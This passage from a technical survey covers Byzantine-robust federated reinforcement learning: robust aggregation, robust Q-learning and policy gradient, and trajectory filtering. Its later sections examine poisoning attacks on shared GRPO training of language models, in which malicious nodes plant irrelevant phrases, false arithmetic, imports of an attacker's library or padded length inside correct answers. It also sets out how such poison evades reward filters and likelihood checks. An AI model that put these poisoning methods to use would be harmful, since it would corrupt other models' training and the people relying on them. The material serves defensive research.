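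Their estimator, Weighted-Clique, handles batches of different sizes. Each contributor reports an average and the number of observations behind it. The trainer then does the following:

1. It cuts the 2f largest batch sizes down to the next largest one.
2. It draws a confidence interval around each average, using the reduced sizes.
3. It finds the largest set of contributors whose intervals all share a point.
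4. It averages their reports, weighted by the reduced sizes.

Suppose the trainer wants the success rate of some action. Five honest contributors have 100 observations each, one has 400 and another has 1,000. Three attackers each claim a million observations. The seventh-largest batch has 100 observations, so the trainer treats every batch as having 100. The honest averages are 0.44, 0.47, 0.49, 0.50, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55. With an accepted failure probability of 5%, the interval around each average extends 0.17 to either side. If the attackers report 0.95, their intervals overlap none of the honest ones and the estimate is 0.50. If they report 0.75, all ten intervals overlap and the estimate is 0.575.

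If every batch had a hundred times as much data, the intervals would be a tenth as wide and would leave a tenth as much room for this attack. The guarantee is much looser than the example suggests. For batches of 100, it allows an error of 0.50, which makes it nearly useless for a success rate.

Reducing the batch sizes stops attackers from gaining weight by lying about how much data they have, but it also wastes honest contributors' data, because a contributor with 1,000 observations counts no more than one with 100. Chen and colleagues show that some of this loss is unavoidable. Even if a few honest contributors had unlimited data, no method could fully use it, because the trainer can't know that those few are honest.

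Byzan-UCBVI uses this estimator for online learning, in which contributors explore while they train. The server works backwards from the last step of the task. For each state-action pair, it collects each contributor's average of the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It combines these averages with Weighted-Clique, adds the estimator's error bound as a bonus for uncertain actions, and picks the action with the highest total. All honest contributors then follow the same policy, which keeps their batch sizes similar. A contributor requests an update when one of its counts has doubled, and the server ignores any contributor that sends more requests than an honest contributor's counts could produce.

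The guarantee covers regret, the reward that honest contributors lose compared with the best policy. Per contributor and attempt, regret falls with the number of attempts K in proportion to

(1/√n + α) / √K

so the policies become near-optimal on average. The malicious fraction may be at most (1 − 1/n)/3, which is exactly three among ten. Weighted-Clique needs 2f + 1 contributors with data on a pair, and this limit ensures that the honest ones can supply them alone.

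Byzan-PEVI learns offline, from logs that contributors recorded earlier. It subtracts the error bound instead of adding it, so it avoids actions with little reliable data. It also tolerates a malicious fraction below 1/3, and its policy performs nearly as well as any policy that the honest logs cover well. If three of ten contributors are attackers who send nothing, Weighted-Clique returns an estimate for an action in a given state only if all seven honest contributors have tried it there. Otherwise, the server gives that action the lowest possible value in that state. Longer logs do not help if they still lack the missing combination of state and action.

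### Robust Q-learning

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, prove a similar result for Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state and stores it in a table, Q. The usual update after each observation is noisy, and letting contributors update their own tables would also make the honest tables drift apart. In the new algorithm, Robust Async-Fed-Q, the server sends out one table and contributors leave it unchanged for a whole round. For each state-action pair, a contributor averages

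reward + γ × (highest value in the table for the next state)

over all its visits. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The server takes a trimmed mean of the contributors' averages for each pair and moves its table towards the result. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the data.

For T observations per contributor, the largest error in the table is on the order of

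1/√(v · n · T) + α/√(v · T)

where v is the frequency of the least-visited pair and α may be anything below 1/2. Both terms vanish as T grows. Maity and Mitra call this the first result in federated reinforcement learning to combine a benefit from extra contributors with an attackers' error that vanishes, but Byzan-UCBVI's regret already had both properties.

The theorem never applies to fewer than 15 contributors, so it doesn't cover the running example. For the researchers' grid world, with 100 states and 50 actions, it requires more than 500,000 observations per contributor in every round. Their experiments with different round lengths used between 500 and 64,000.

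Two extensions relax other assumptions. The first lets each contributor see only part of the environment, provided that malicious contributors are a minority of those who can observe any given state-action pair. If only four of the ten contributors can reach some state, two attackers among those four are too many. The second allows consecutive observations to depend on one another, as they do in a real rollout, but the proof relies on discarding most of the data. In a test with 8,400 observations per contributor, keeping one in 140, as the theory prescribes, gave an error of 4.98, compared with 0.02 when contributors kept everything.

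In the main experiments, plain averaging became useless when 0.1% of 2,000 contributors sent extreme values, while the robust version remained stable with 20% malicious. On the small game CliffWalking, tripling the number of contributors to 4,800 halved the error from 0.26 to 0.13 when 0.25% of them were malicious. The tests provide less evidence about subtle attacks. In one test, attackers sent the honest average plus one standard deviation, but only five of 2,000 contributors were malicious, so even a plain average would have moved by just 0.0025 standard deviations.

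### The error that extra contributors cannot remove

Setting Maity and Mitra's error to ε and solving for T gives roughly (1/n + α²)/ε² observations per contributor, the same factor as in Ganesh and colleagues' result. The α² is unavoidable, because Maity and Mitra prove that any method has an error at least on the order of α/√T with a probability of at least 1/4.

The proof uses a problem with a single state and a single action, so the trainer only has to estimate an average reward. Each contributor reports T noisy rewards, whose average is typically within 1/√T of the true average, in units of the noise's standard deviation. The proof compares two possible worlds whose true averages differ by about α/√T. Honest reports look almost the same in both, and there are enough malicious contributors to hide the remaining difference. The trainer therefore sees identical statistics in both worlds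 and must be wrong in at least one. Adding contributors doesn't help, because the trainer only measures the same statistics more precisely. Collecting more rewards from each contributor does help, because it makes the honest reports in the two worlds easier to tell apart.

Maity and Mitra describe their upper and lower bounds as nearly matching, which is true of the dependence on α and T. But the upper bound also contains 1/(1 − γ)^(5/2) where the lower bound has 1/(1 − γ), a difference of a factor of 1,000 at γ = 0.99. Ganesh and colleagues take their lower bound from a 2018 theorem by Alistarh and colleagues about ordinary gradient descent, and say only that they believe it carries over to their setting.

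Some error remains even with unlimited rollouts if honest contributors work in different environments, because their updates still differ. Allouah and colleagues' lower bound applies to this spread. With three attackers among ten contributors, no aggregation rule can guarantee an error below 0.87 times the spread.

### Applying the theorems to language models

The methods of Chen and colleagues and of Maity and Mitra need repeated visits to the same state. A language model's state includes all the text so far, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt can lead to ten billion states after two tokens. Contributors would almost never revisit a state beyond the first few tokens. Both teams leave methods that generalise across states to future work.

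The policy gradient theorems at least allow neural networks, but their assumptions fit language models badly. Ganesh and colleagues require every direction in parameter space to change the policy. Language models turn output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities. If the output layer has its own weights, adding the same vector to every token's weights therefore doesn't change the policy. The lower bound on how much the policy changes is then zero, and the theorem's step size, which divides by that bound, is infinite. Jordan and colleagues don't need this assumption, but they guarantee only convergence to a stationary point.

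The bounded-variance assumption is easier to justify because rewards and completion lengths are limited, but the bound on a rollout's gradient grows with its length. The trainer also doesn't know the true variance in advance, and it changes during training as successes become more common. Both policy gradient proofs discount later rewards, whereas standard GRPO gives every token of a completion the same advantage. The constants in both proofs contain 1/(1 − γ), which is infinite without discounting.

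Identical environments are realistic if the trainer assigns prompts at random from one collection and grades every answer the same way, but not if contributors choose their own prompts or train on private data, as hospitals would.

All four methods work in synchronous rounds. The "asynchronous" in Robust Async-Fed-Q means that a contributor observes one state-action pair at a time, not that its messages may arrive late. Ganesh and colleagues list delayed contributions as an open problem.

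The guarantees also depend on full participation. Jordan and colleagues count a contributor who fails to reply as Byzantine, so with 13 contributors, three of them attackers, the guarantee no longer holds if one honest machine goes offline. In Res-NHARPG, each honest estimate averages gradients from every round since the start. A newcomer's estimates would therefore be much noisier than the others', and the proof does not cover contributors who join midway.

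| Result | Who combines the contributions | What contributors send | Malicious fraction tolerated | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecByzPG (Jordan and colleagues) | Every contributor, followed by an agreement step | Gradients and parameters | Below 1/4, or below 1/5 with the fast version | Identical environments, bounded variance, synchronous exchange between all contributors | Stationary point |
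| Res-NHARPG (Ganesh and colleagues) | Trusted server | Running gradient estimates | Below 1/2 | Identical environments, bounded variance, every parameter direction affects the policy | Near-optimal policy, up to an approximation error |
| Byzan-UCBVI and Byzan-PEVI (Chen and colleagues) | Trusted server | Averages and counts for each state-action pair | At most (1 − 1/n)/3 online, below 1/3 offline | Finite table, identical environments, known α; good coverage if offline | Near-optimal policy on average online; close to any well-covered policy offline |
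| Robust Async-Fed-Q (Maity and Mitra) | Trusted server | Averages for each state-action pair | Below 1/2, with at least 15 contributors | Finite table, identical environments, known α, enough visits to every pair | Near-optimal value table |

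## Filtering trajectories, and the loss of rare successes

The rules in the earlier sections mostly apply to one averaged update per contributor. A trainer that receives rollouts can evaluate each one separately, dropping a contributor's bad rollouts and keeping the good ones. But in reinforcement learning the most unusual rollout is often the most useful, so a filter that removes outliers can discard it.

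### What changes when the unit is one rollout

If ten contributors send 16 rollouts each, the trainer can compare 160 rollouts instead of ten averaged updates. In the running example, 48 of the rollouts are malicious. The larger sample gives a better estimate of the normal spread, but each item is noisier. Averaging 16 independent rollouts divides their noise by four, and a filter on single rollouts loses that reduction. Suppose every malicious rollout shifts its gradient by one standard deviation of a single rollout. The attacker's averaged update then stands out because it is four standard deviations of an averaged update from the honest mean, while each of its rollouts looks ordinary.

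### Filtered Policy Gradient

*Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies an adversary that may corrupt a fraction ε of all episodes, the paper's word for rollouts. The adversary knows the task and the learning algorithm and sees everything that has happened so far. It can arbitrarily change the reward and the next state at any step of a corrupted episode. Three contributors who supply three in ten rollouts correspond to ε = 0.3.

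The starting point is an algorithm called natural policy gradient. In each iteration, it fits a linear formula that predicts the long-run reward of an action from features of the state and action. It then moves the policy's parameters along the fitted coefficients. Corrupted episodes do their damage by distorting the fit. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) therefore replaces the ordinary regression with SEVER, an existing robust method that works as follows:

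1. Fit the formula to the episodes that remain.
2. For each episode, compute the gradient of its squared prediction error, which shows how the episode pulls on the coefficients. Subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most, and score each episode by its squared component in that direction.
4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every episode that scores at least that much, and start again.

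A small share of episodes can move the fit far only if they pull it strongly in the same direction, which raises the variance in that direction. The filter removes each episode with probability proportional to its score. The proof shows that while the variance is too high, corrupted episodes account for at least half of the total score, so each pass removes, on average, at least as many corrupted episodes as honest ones.

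The guarantees concern the reward lost compared with the best policy. The last two columns show only how the bounds scale, without their constants.

| Case | Order of the loss | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, in the worst case | at least ε | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Natural policy gradient, corrupted rewards between 0 and 1 | at most √ε | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| FPG, corrupted rewards of any size | at most ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.74 |

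FPG's bound is weaker than the one without a filter because it covers a stronger attacker. The lost reward grows with the square root of the fit's squared error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each corrupted episode has a limited effect on the fit, so the squared error is on the order of ε and the lost reward is on the order of √ε. If rewards can have any size, the squared error is on the order of √ε even after filtering, so the lost reward is on the order of ε^(1/4). Neither theorem requires the trainer to know ε. If the trainer grades answers itself as 0 or 1, rewards are bounded and the theory gives no reason to add the filter.

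The constants make both bounds loose. For a small tabular task, the bound without a filter is √(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵), where A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor, and κ measures how well the starting situations cover those the best policy visits. With two actions, perfect coverage (κ = 1) and γ = 0.9, the bound falls below the highest possible reward only if ε is under about 0.05%. The analysis of SEVER assumes at most 1/16 of episodes are corrupted, about a fifth of the share in the running example.

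Both theorems also assume that the trainer can start episodes in situations that cover what the best policy does, which removes much of the difficulty of finding rare successes. Zhang and colleagues analyse another version that explores for itself. Its loss is on the order of d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features, so the guarantee is useless when there are many features.

### An attack made of ordinary rollouts

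The proof of the lower limit compares two possible worlds. One action leads to a good outcome with probability (1 − ε)/2 in the first world and (1 + ε)/2 in the second, while the other action succeeds half the time in both. In the first world, the adversary changes some of the bad outcomes of the first action into good ones until the data look exactly like data from the second world. No filter on single rollouts can detect this attack, because each corrupted rollout looks like an ordinary success. For any algorithm, there is a world in which it has at least a 1/4 chance of losing ε/2 of the highest possible reward, or 15% at ε = 0.3.

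More data don't help if the trainer doesn't know who sent each rollout. In Maity and Mitra's result, the unavoidable error caused by attackers shrinks as each contributor collects more observations, because the trainer knows who sent what. Suppose an action succeeds 41% of the time and three of the ten contributors report only successes. The pooled success rate is 0.7 × 41% + 30% ≈ 59%, the same as from ten honest contributors if the action succeeded 59% of the time. The trainer can't distinguish these two cases from the pooled rollouts, but it could if it knew who sent each one, because three contributors would have a success rate of 100%.

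### The 2021 robot experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested FPG in 2021 on six simulated robot tasks. They built it into Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one step. The attacker corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64, using the factor that did the most damage to each algorithm. TRPO failed completely under attack. FPG matched TRPO's attack-free performance both with and without the attack. In a demonstration with a factor of 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards, while one trained with FPG learned to run forwards.

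On the humanoid, the hardest task, TRPO withstood factors of 1, 2 and 4 without a filter, which fits the theorem about bounded rewards. The filter caught a larger share of the corrupted data as the factor rose. The attacker could vary only this factor, so the tests don't show how well FPG would work against rollouts crafted to pass the filter.

The filter in these experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. It removes single time steps, and always a fixed share of them, 2ε in total, however clean the data look. With 25,000 steps per iteration and ε = 0.01, it removes about 500 steps. The robots earn some reward at almost every step, so losing the 500 most unusual steps does little harm. If rewards came only from rare successes, most of the steps removed would belong to those successes. The theorem's filter would probably keep them, because it stops removing data once the variance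 is normal. Sixteen rollouts with one success have a reward variance of 0.06, compared with 0.25 when half succeed.

### Wrong actions in Pong and Breakout

Without a filter, a small share of bad rollouts can stop training. In *Ubiquitous Distributed Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues, 2020), 16 workers played an Atari game and pooled their experience to train one policy. Faulty workers sometimes took the opposite of the action the policy chose. In Pong, training failed when 20% of actions were wrong, was slightly unstable at 10% and looked normal at 5%. In Breakout, training did not converge at 10%, and the result was acceptable only at 2.5%.

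These percentages appear to be shares of one worker's actions, not of all 16 workers' actions. In Pong, a single worker that was always wrong (6.25% of the pool) stopped all progress, so training could hardly have worked with 10% of all actions wrong. If this interpretation is right, training failed when about 1.25% of all actions were wrong in Pong and about 0.6% in Breakout. Zhao and colleagues found that the total share of wrong actions mattered more than how those actions were spread across workers and updates.

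The study is small and tested no defence, but random actions also did serious harm in Fang and colleagues' 2025 tests, even with trimmed-mean aggregation. A filter on single rollouts would have trouble recognising an occasional wrong action, because an honest policy also takes wrong actions while exploring.

### One success in sixteen

Suppose no contributor is malicious, and the policy attempts a prompt 16 times and succeeds once. The success is the outlier by any measure based on reward, and GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87, compared with −0.26 for each failure.

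A trainer that trims one rollout from each end of the ranking removes the success and one failure. If it computes the advantages after trimming, the fourteen remaining rewards are all zero, and so are the advantages. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) points out, using a real group of eight failures, that no rescaling can recover a gradient from such a group. If the trainer computes the advantages before trimming, the fourteen failures keep their advantages of −0.26. The update then makes those wrong answers less likely but does not reinforce the right one.

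The median and Krum would probably discard the success too, just as they can discard a round's only useful update when contributors send averages. Blagoev and colleagues reject filters on outlying rewards because a model early in training needs its few high-reward completions.

In a large batch, trimming a share β from each end removes every success if the success rate is below β. In a small group, the number of successes varies by chance. The table shows how many groups of 16 still contain both a success and a failure after trimming. If a group lacks either one, every advantage in it is zero.

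| Success rate | No trimming | One from each end | Five from each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 1.1% | almost none |
| 10% | 81% | 49% | 0.3% |
| 50% | almost all | almost all | 79% |

Protecting against three malicious contributors in ten requires trimming five of 16 trajectories from each end, because 0.3 × 16 is 4.8, which rounds up to five. With that much trimming, the policy would learn almost nothing from prompts it solves one time in ten.

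The median is much less harmful as a baseline, where the trainer subtracts it from each reward and still uses the rollouts. With one success in 16, the median reward is 0, so the success has an advantage of 1 and the failures have 0. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that with a median baseline, the policy learns only from successes on hard prompts and only from failures on easy ones, switching abruptly at a success rate of one half. *MC-GRPO* (2026) uses a median baseline for small groups. It generates one extra completion and drops only the one at the median, which has zero advantage, so the completions with the highest and lowest rewards remain. Training rewards rose faster and further than with a mean baseline, although the gain was modest in groups of four.

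### How much learning depends on rare successes

The most direct evidence comes from *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trained small models, with up to 85 million parameters, on a toy task that required learning to use a hammer on a chest. The models learned this from a group of attempts only if at least one attempt used the hammer and succeeded. A second success in the same group added little. The paper therefore predicts learning from the expected number of groups with at least one success, calculated by adding up each group's chance of containing one over the whole run. When the behaviour was rare, the model in each run learned it everywhere or not at all.

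The rule held across 910 runs with twelve changes to the training recipe. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups required, and dividing the advantage by the group's spread, as standard GRPO does, raised that number by about half. Model size made no detectable difference, although the largest model was far smaller than those in current use. At a success rate of 1%, trimming one rollout from each end cuts the share of usable groups from 15% to 1.1%, so by this rule the run would need about 14 times as many groups.

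A lone success doesn't always mean that success is rare. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) took prompts that a 4-billion-parameter model had solved once in eight attempts and sampled 128 answers to each. A true success rate of one in eight would give about 16 correct answers, but there were fewer than 16 for 24 of the 50 prompts from one mathematics dataset and for 15 of the 50 from another. For the other prompts, dropping the lone success probably only delays learning, because another will soon occur, but for the hardest prompts the next success may take hundreds of attempts.

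Standard GRPO already neglects unusual solutions. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked the correct answers to each problem by their probability before training and found that GRPO almost never made the least likely ones more probable. Those answers matter most for pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts is right. *F-GRPO* (2026) modifies GRPO to protect rare correct solutions. With 8 rollouts per prompt, its pass@256 on mathematics was 70.3%, about the same as ordinary GRPO's 70.1% with 32 rollouts. A filter that removes unusual successes would worsen GRPO's neglect of them.

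Evidence also suggests that failures are useful by themselves. *CoRPO* (2025) summarises work in which penalising only wrong answers improved results for every number of attempts, while reinforcing only correct answers reduced the diversity of solutions. The fourteen failures left after trimming can therefore still be useful if they keep their negative advantages. But a penalty moves probability towards all other answers, right or wrong, so it probably helps most when the model already finds the right answer fairly often.

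### Keeping the extremes on purpose

*Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) introduces PODS, a method that discards rollouts to save computation. Many machines can generate rollouts at once, but the training step quickly runs out of memory. PODS generates n rollouts per prompt and, almost the reverse of trimming, trains on the subset of m whose rewards have the highest variance.

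Xu and colleagues prove that this subset always consists of the k highest and m − k lowest rewards, for some k. This holds because replacing a selected reward with one further from the selection's mean never lowers the variance. If rewards are 0 or 1, taking half of the subset from the top and half from the bottom maximizes the variance. For 16 rollouts with one success and m = 4, the trainer keeps the success and three failures, with advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. A random choice of four would keep the success a quarter of the time. Choosing four at evenly spaced percentiles would never keep it, because the highest of the four is at the 87.5th percentile and the success is in the top 6.25%.

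In tests with models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, PODS reached ordinary GRPO's best accuracy at least 1.7 times faster. On school mathematics problems with one 3-billion-parameter model, selecting for maximum variance beat selecting at random, at evenly spaced percentiles, or only for the highest rewards. These results support keeping both the highest and lowest rewards, but they don't isolate the value of rare successes, because the rewards also included points for correct formatting.

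The same rule gives more influence to an attacker with a correct answer. If the only success among 16 rollouts is malicious, ordinary GRPO gives it a weight of 3.87/16 = 0.24 in the average, and maximum-variance selection with m = 4 raises that to 1.73/4 = 0.43. A trainer that uses such a rule on untrusted rollouts should therefore check them before selecting.

### Safer ways to treat an outlier

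The trainer can limit an outlier's influence without removing it. Capping advantages at 2, for example, would leave the lone success in 16 with about half of its effect. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) tests a more elaborate version on saved scores from a reward model, a network that rates answers. Altering one of 16 scores by 16 standard deviations moved the group's mean by one standard deviation and a robust estimate of the centre by only 0.06.

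Making the centre robust was not enough, because GRPO also divides by the spread. In one comparison, the altered score inflated the spread 28-fold, which shrank the differences between the other answers to 3.5% of their proper size. The full method therefore also caps each score's distance from the centre. This is useful when a reward model can produce extreme scores, but it does little about malicious rollouts with a genuine reward of 1.

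A second option is to filter on something other than reward. Blagoev and colleagues, for example, check whether the policy could plausibly have produced the text. The check has to be lenient, because rare successes are improbable. A solution that the policy finds 1% of the time might depend on ten choices, each with a probability of 63%. A filter that examines one token at a time would accept it, but one that rejects the least likely completions might reject it. SEVER's scores have the same problem, since they depend on how badly the formula predicted the reward, and the reward for a rare success is hard to predict.

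Verifying outliers is more promising where an independent check exists. If 1% of honest rollouts succeed, there are few enough successes for the trainer to examine each one closely, regrading the answer and confirming that the contributor used the assigned prompt and policy. The trainer should not reject a success merely because it can't repeat it, since at a 1% success rate it would need about 300 fresh attempts to have a 95% chance of producing another.

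New attempts can still help a model learn. *XRPO* (2025) gives extra rollouts to prompts that have had few so far. If a prompt has produced no successes, it shows the model verified solutions to similar problems before the model tries again. In an open run, a malicious solution that passed verification could spread to other prompts this way.

The trainer can also judge contributors by their record instead of judging each rollout by its reward. Suppose everyone works on random prompts with the same policy, which succeeds 1% of the time. Over 100 steps with 16 rollouts each, an honest contributor should have about 16 successes, give or take four. The trainer should investigate a contributor with 160, but it doesn't discard a rollout merely because it succeeded. Like Karimireddy and colleagues' momentum, this works only if contributors cannot easily replace an account that has a bad record.

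An adaptive attacker would keep its success rate at 1% and put unwanted text into its successful rollouts. If three in ten contributors did this, they would supply about 30% of all successful rollouts, and their success counts would look the same as everyone else's.

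## Poisoned completions in shared GRPO training

Unwanted text inside a correct answer is hard to filter out because the answer earns its reward legitimately. Blagoev and colleagues tested how such text spreads among language models that train on one another's completions. They released the study in November 2025 and published it in the ACL proceedings in July 2026.

### Models that train on one another's answers

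The networks in the study have no central trainer, so each node updates its own model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system of this kind, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), from the decentralised-training company Gensyn. A SAPO node broadcasts a question, the correct answer, the method for checking it and the node's own completions. Other nodes choose some of these completions and train on them as if their own models had written them, however unlikely those models were to do so.

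In the main experiment, eight 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained on puzzles in logic, arithmetic and similar subjects for 2,000 rounds. In each round, every node trained on eight questions, with eight completions per question. Amico and colleagues varied how many of the eight questions came from other nodes.

| Own questions | Questions from other nodes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 562 |
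| 6 | 2 | 854 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 |
| 2 | 6 | 946 |

An even mix earned 94% more reward than no sharing. Some of this gain may come from selection, because only nodes that shared could skip questions whose completions all had zero advantage. Performance fluctuated more when nodes relied heavily on others' completions. The benefit was less consistent in a public demonstration with thousands of volunteer nodes. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters learned more in the network than alone, but slightly larger and stronger Qwen3 models did about equally well either way.

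Amico and colleagues gave a separate reward for correct formatting but soon removed it, because the right format spread through the network almost immediately without it. Other habits could presumably spread the same way if they appear in answers that score well. The researchers acknowledge that trust can't be assumed in a large network and suggest filtering shared completions as future work. A SAPO node sends the answer key with its completions, so a receiver that did not check the key independently might reward wrong answers.

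### One advantage for every token

Standard GRPO applies a completion's advantage to every token, so training on a correct answer that opens with an irrelevant phrase makes both the phrase and the calculation more likely. Once honest models start to write the phrase themselves, the reward does not discourage it, because their answers are still correct.

An attacker can submit several poisoned answers to the same question, but each one lowers the advantage of the others. Suppose a share q of the group is poisoned and correct, and the rest is wrong. Each poisoned completion then has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q). Their combined weight in the average is

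q · √((1 − q)/q) = √(q(1 − q))

The weight is greatest, at 0.5, when half of the group is poisoned. It is still 0.4 when only a fifth is.

GRPO does not have this weakness if one trusted party generates all the completions. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who falsify the human preference data used in other training methods. They consider GRPO essentially immune to that attack because the model generates its own completions and a fixed rule grades them. They exclude decentralised training from this conclusion, citing the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues.

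### Vertical and horizontal sharing

In vertical sharing, which SAPO uses, each node chooses its own prompts and writes all the completions for them. In horizontal sharing, all nodes answer the same prompts, and each writes part of every group. With four nodes and 12 completions per prompt, a node in a vertical network writes all 12 completions for a quarter of the prompts, while a node in a horizontal network writes three of the 12 for every prompt.

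In vertical sharing, an attacker writes every answer in a group. It can fill half of the group with poisoned correct answers and the other half with gibberish, which gives the poisoned answers the maximum weight of 0.5. In horizontal sharing, honest nodes write the rest of the group. Their correct answers raise the group's mean reward, which reduces the advantage of the poisoned ones.

The table shows the combined weight of the poisoned completions, averaged over all prompts. It assumes that every poisoned answer is correct and that the attacker in a vertical network fills half of each group with gibberish.

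| Honest success rate | Horizontal, 10% malicious | Vertical, 10% malicious | Horizontal, 30% malicious | Vertical, 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

By this measure, a horizontal attack is stronger at first but weakens as honest models improve, while a vertical attack keeps its strength throughout training. Honest nodes in a vertical network also do little to counteract the poison, because the advantages in a group sum to zero and a group in which no completion contains the phrase therefore barely changes the phrase's probability.

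### What the honest models learned

Blagoev and colleagues used four nodes, one of them malicious (25%), with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. The models solved school mathematics problems in words or by writing code, with 12 completions per prompt. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For the first three attacks in the table, the success rate is the share of honest nodes' completions that contained the unwanted content.

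| Attack | Sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase | Horizontal | Close to 100% within about 40 iterations |
| False arithmetic | Vertical | About 90% |
| Code that uses the attacker's library | Horizontal | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Vertical | Length more than doubled |

The phrase can be almost anything. In another test, the attacker put a nonsense phrase at the start of every sentence.

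The false-arithmetic attack requires vertical sharing because the attacker has to choose questions whose solutions add or multiply two and two. The attacker's solutions give the wrong result for that step but continue with the correct number, so the final answer is still right. Honest models that learned this error sometimes carried it through to the final answer, and their accuracy on such questions fell considerably.

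The success rates leave out some of the harm. Honest models made other errors with the same sums, such as giving 3 for two plus two, but these did not count as successes. Programs that imported the attacker's library without using its functions did not count either, even though importing a Python library is enough to run code from it.

The horizontal phrase attack failed when the share of malicious completions was very low, but the vertical arithmetic attack lost little of its effect at lower shares. Blagoev and colleagues conclude that vertical sharing is easier to attack with few malicious nodes. That is plausible, since the attacker controls whole groups, but the experiments differed in the attack as well as the sharing method. A stronger test would run the same attack under both sharing methods at each malicious fraction.

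The researchers repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters. Most attacks took longer to succeed, which fits the calculation that correct honest answers dilute the poison. The length attack was much more effective than on the smaller models, perhaps because larger models can write longer reasoning. The study did not test models near the size of INTELLECT-2.

### Why simple filters fail

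Filtering out completions with unusual rewards does not help, because a poisoned completion scores 1 like any other correct answer. When correct answers are rare, such a filter would also remove the honest correct ones. Blagoev and colleagues add that the usual robust aggregation rules screen numerical updates for outliers, so they don't directly apply when nodes exchange text.

Blagoev and colleagues tried two strengths of a penalty for moving away from the original model. They found that it gave minimal protection against learning a strange phrase and slowed honest learning.

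Keeping the correct answers secret did not stop the attacks either. The attacker can have the model solve each problem several times, assume the most common answer is right, and build the poisoned completion around it. In tests of the phrase and length attacks, guessing the answers this way worked about as well as knowing them. Guessing should work less well on problems the model usually gets wrong, but it improves as training makes the model better at the task.

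### Checking each token's likelihood

The researchers' less compute-intensive defence is for networks in which all nodes have the same model. Honest nodes choose each token from the model's 50 most likely candidates, so a receiver can run its own copy of the model over a completion and reject it if any token falls outside the top 50. Checking a completion takes one pass through the model, whereas generating it takes a separate step for each token.

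The check stopped the phrase and code attacks. It could not stop the length attack, because the model had written those long answers itself and the attacker had only selected them. It also failed to stop the false-arithmetic attack, because "5" is often among the 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". In an earlier version of the study, Blagoev and colleagues reported that the check detected about 20% of completions with false arithmetic.

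The top-50 rule is lenient because it allows 50 choices for every token. Nearly 10¹⁷ different ten-token passages would pass, including many that the model would almost never write. An adaptive attacker could search for wording that passes the rule and has the desired effect. If nodes published their random seeds and their computations were reproducible bit for bit, a receiver could instead regenerate the completion and check that the two match exactly.

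Keeping the models identical is also difficult. Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) point out in *F-TIS* that if nodes exchange only completions, their models drift apart even when they start out the same, because small rounding differences accumulate. Tokens from honest nodes that fall near the edge of the top 50 could then fail the check, so the nodes would need to synchronise their models regularly.

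### A judge model

The other defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It also works when nodes have different models, and it doesn't require the sender's identity. The judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, checks each completion for errors and irrelevant material, writes a short criticism, and then accepts or rejects the completion. The receiver keeps the original reward if the judge accepts the completion and sets it to 0 otherwise.

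Blagoev and colleagues tested how often different judges accepted completions from two attacks, using 100 completions per attack and four runs per completion. For honest completions, they used high-quality solutions from the mathematics dataset and left out a few in which the judge had found real mistakes.

| Judge | Irrelevant phrase accepted | False arithmetic accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
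|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, no written criticism | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7 billion | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The written criticism made a large difference. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter judge accepted most completions with the phrase. The largest judge was the best at detecting false arithmetic but often ignored the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. The chosen judge was much better at rejecting the phrase but also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. GRPO then treats those correct solutions as failures, which is especially harmful when successes are rare.

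Even if the judge accepts few poisoned completions, they can make up most of the rewarded completions when honest contributors seldom succeed. Suppose ten contributors each write one completion for each of 1,000 prompts, and the three malicious ones always put a phrase in a correct answer. The judge accepts about 112 of their 3,000 completions. If honest contributors succeed half the time, the judge also accepts about 2,600 of their 3,500 correct answers, so 4% of the rewarded completions are poisoned. If they succeed only 1% of the time, it accepts about 52 of their 70 correct answers, and 68% are poisoned.

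The judge nevertheless stopped the phrase attack completely in the experiment. Rejection can actively discourage the phrase, because a rejected completion gets a negative advantage if the same group contains an accepted one. The judge also stopped the code attack, although Blagoev and colleagues had not got the judge to work for code in the earlier version.

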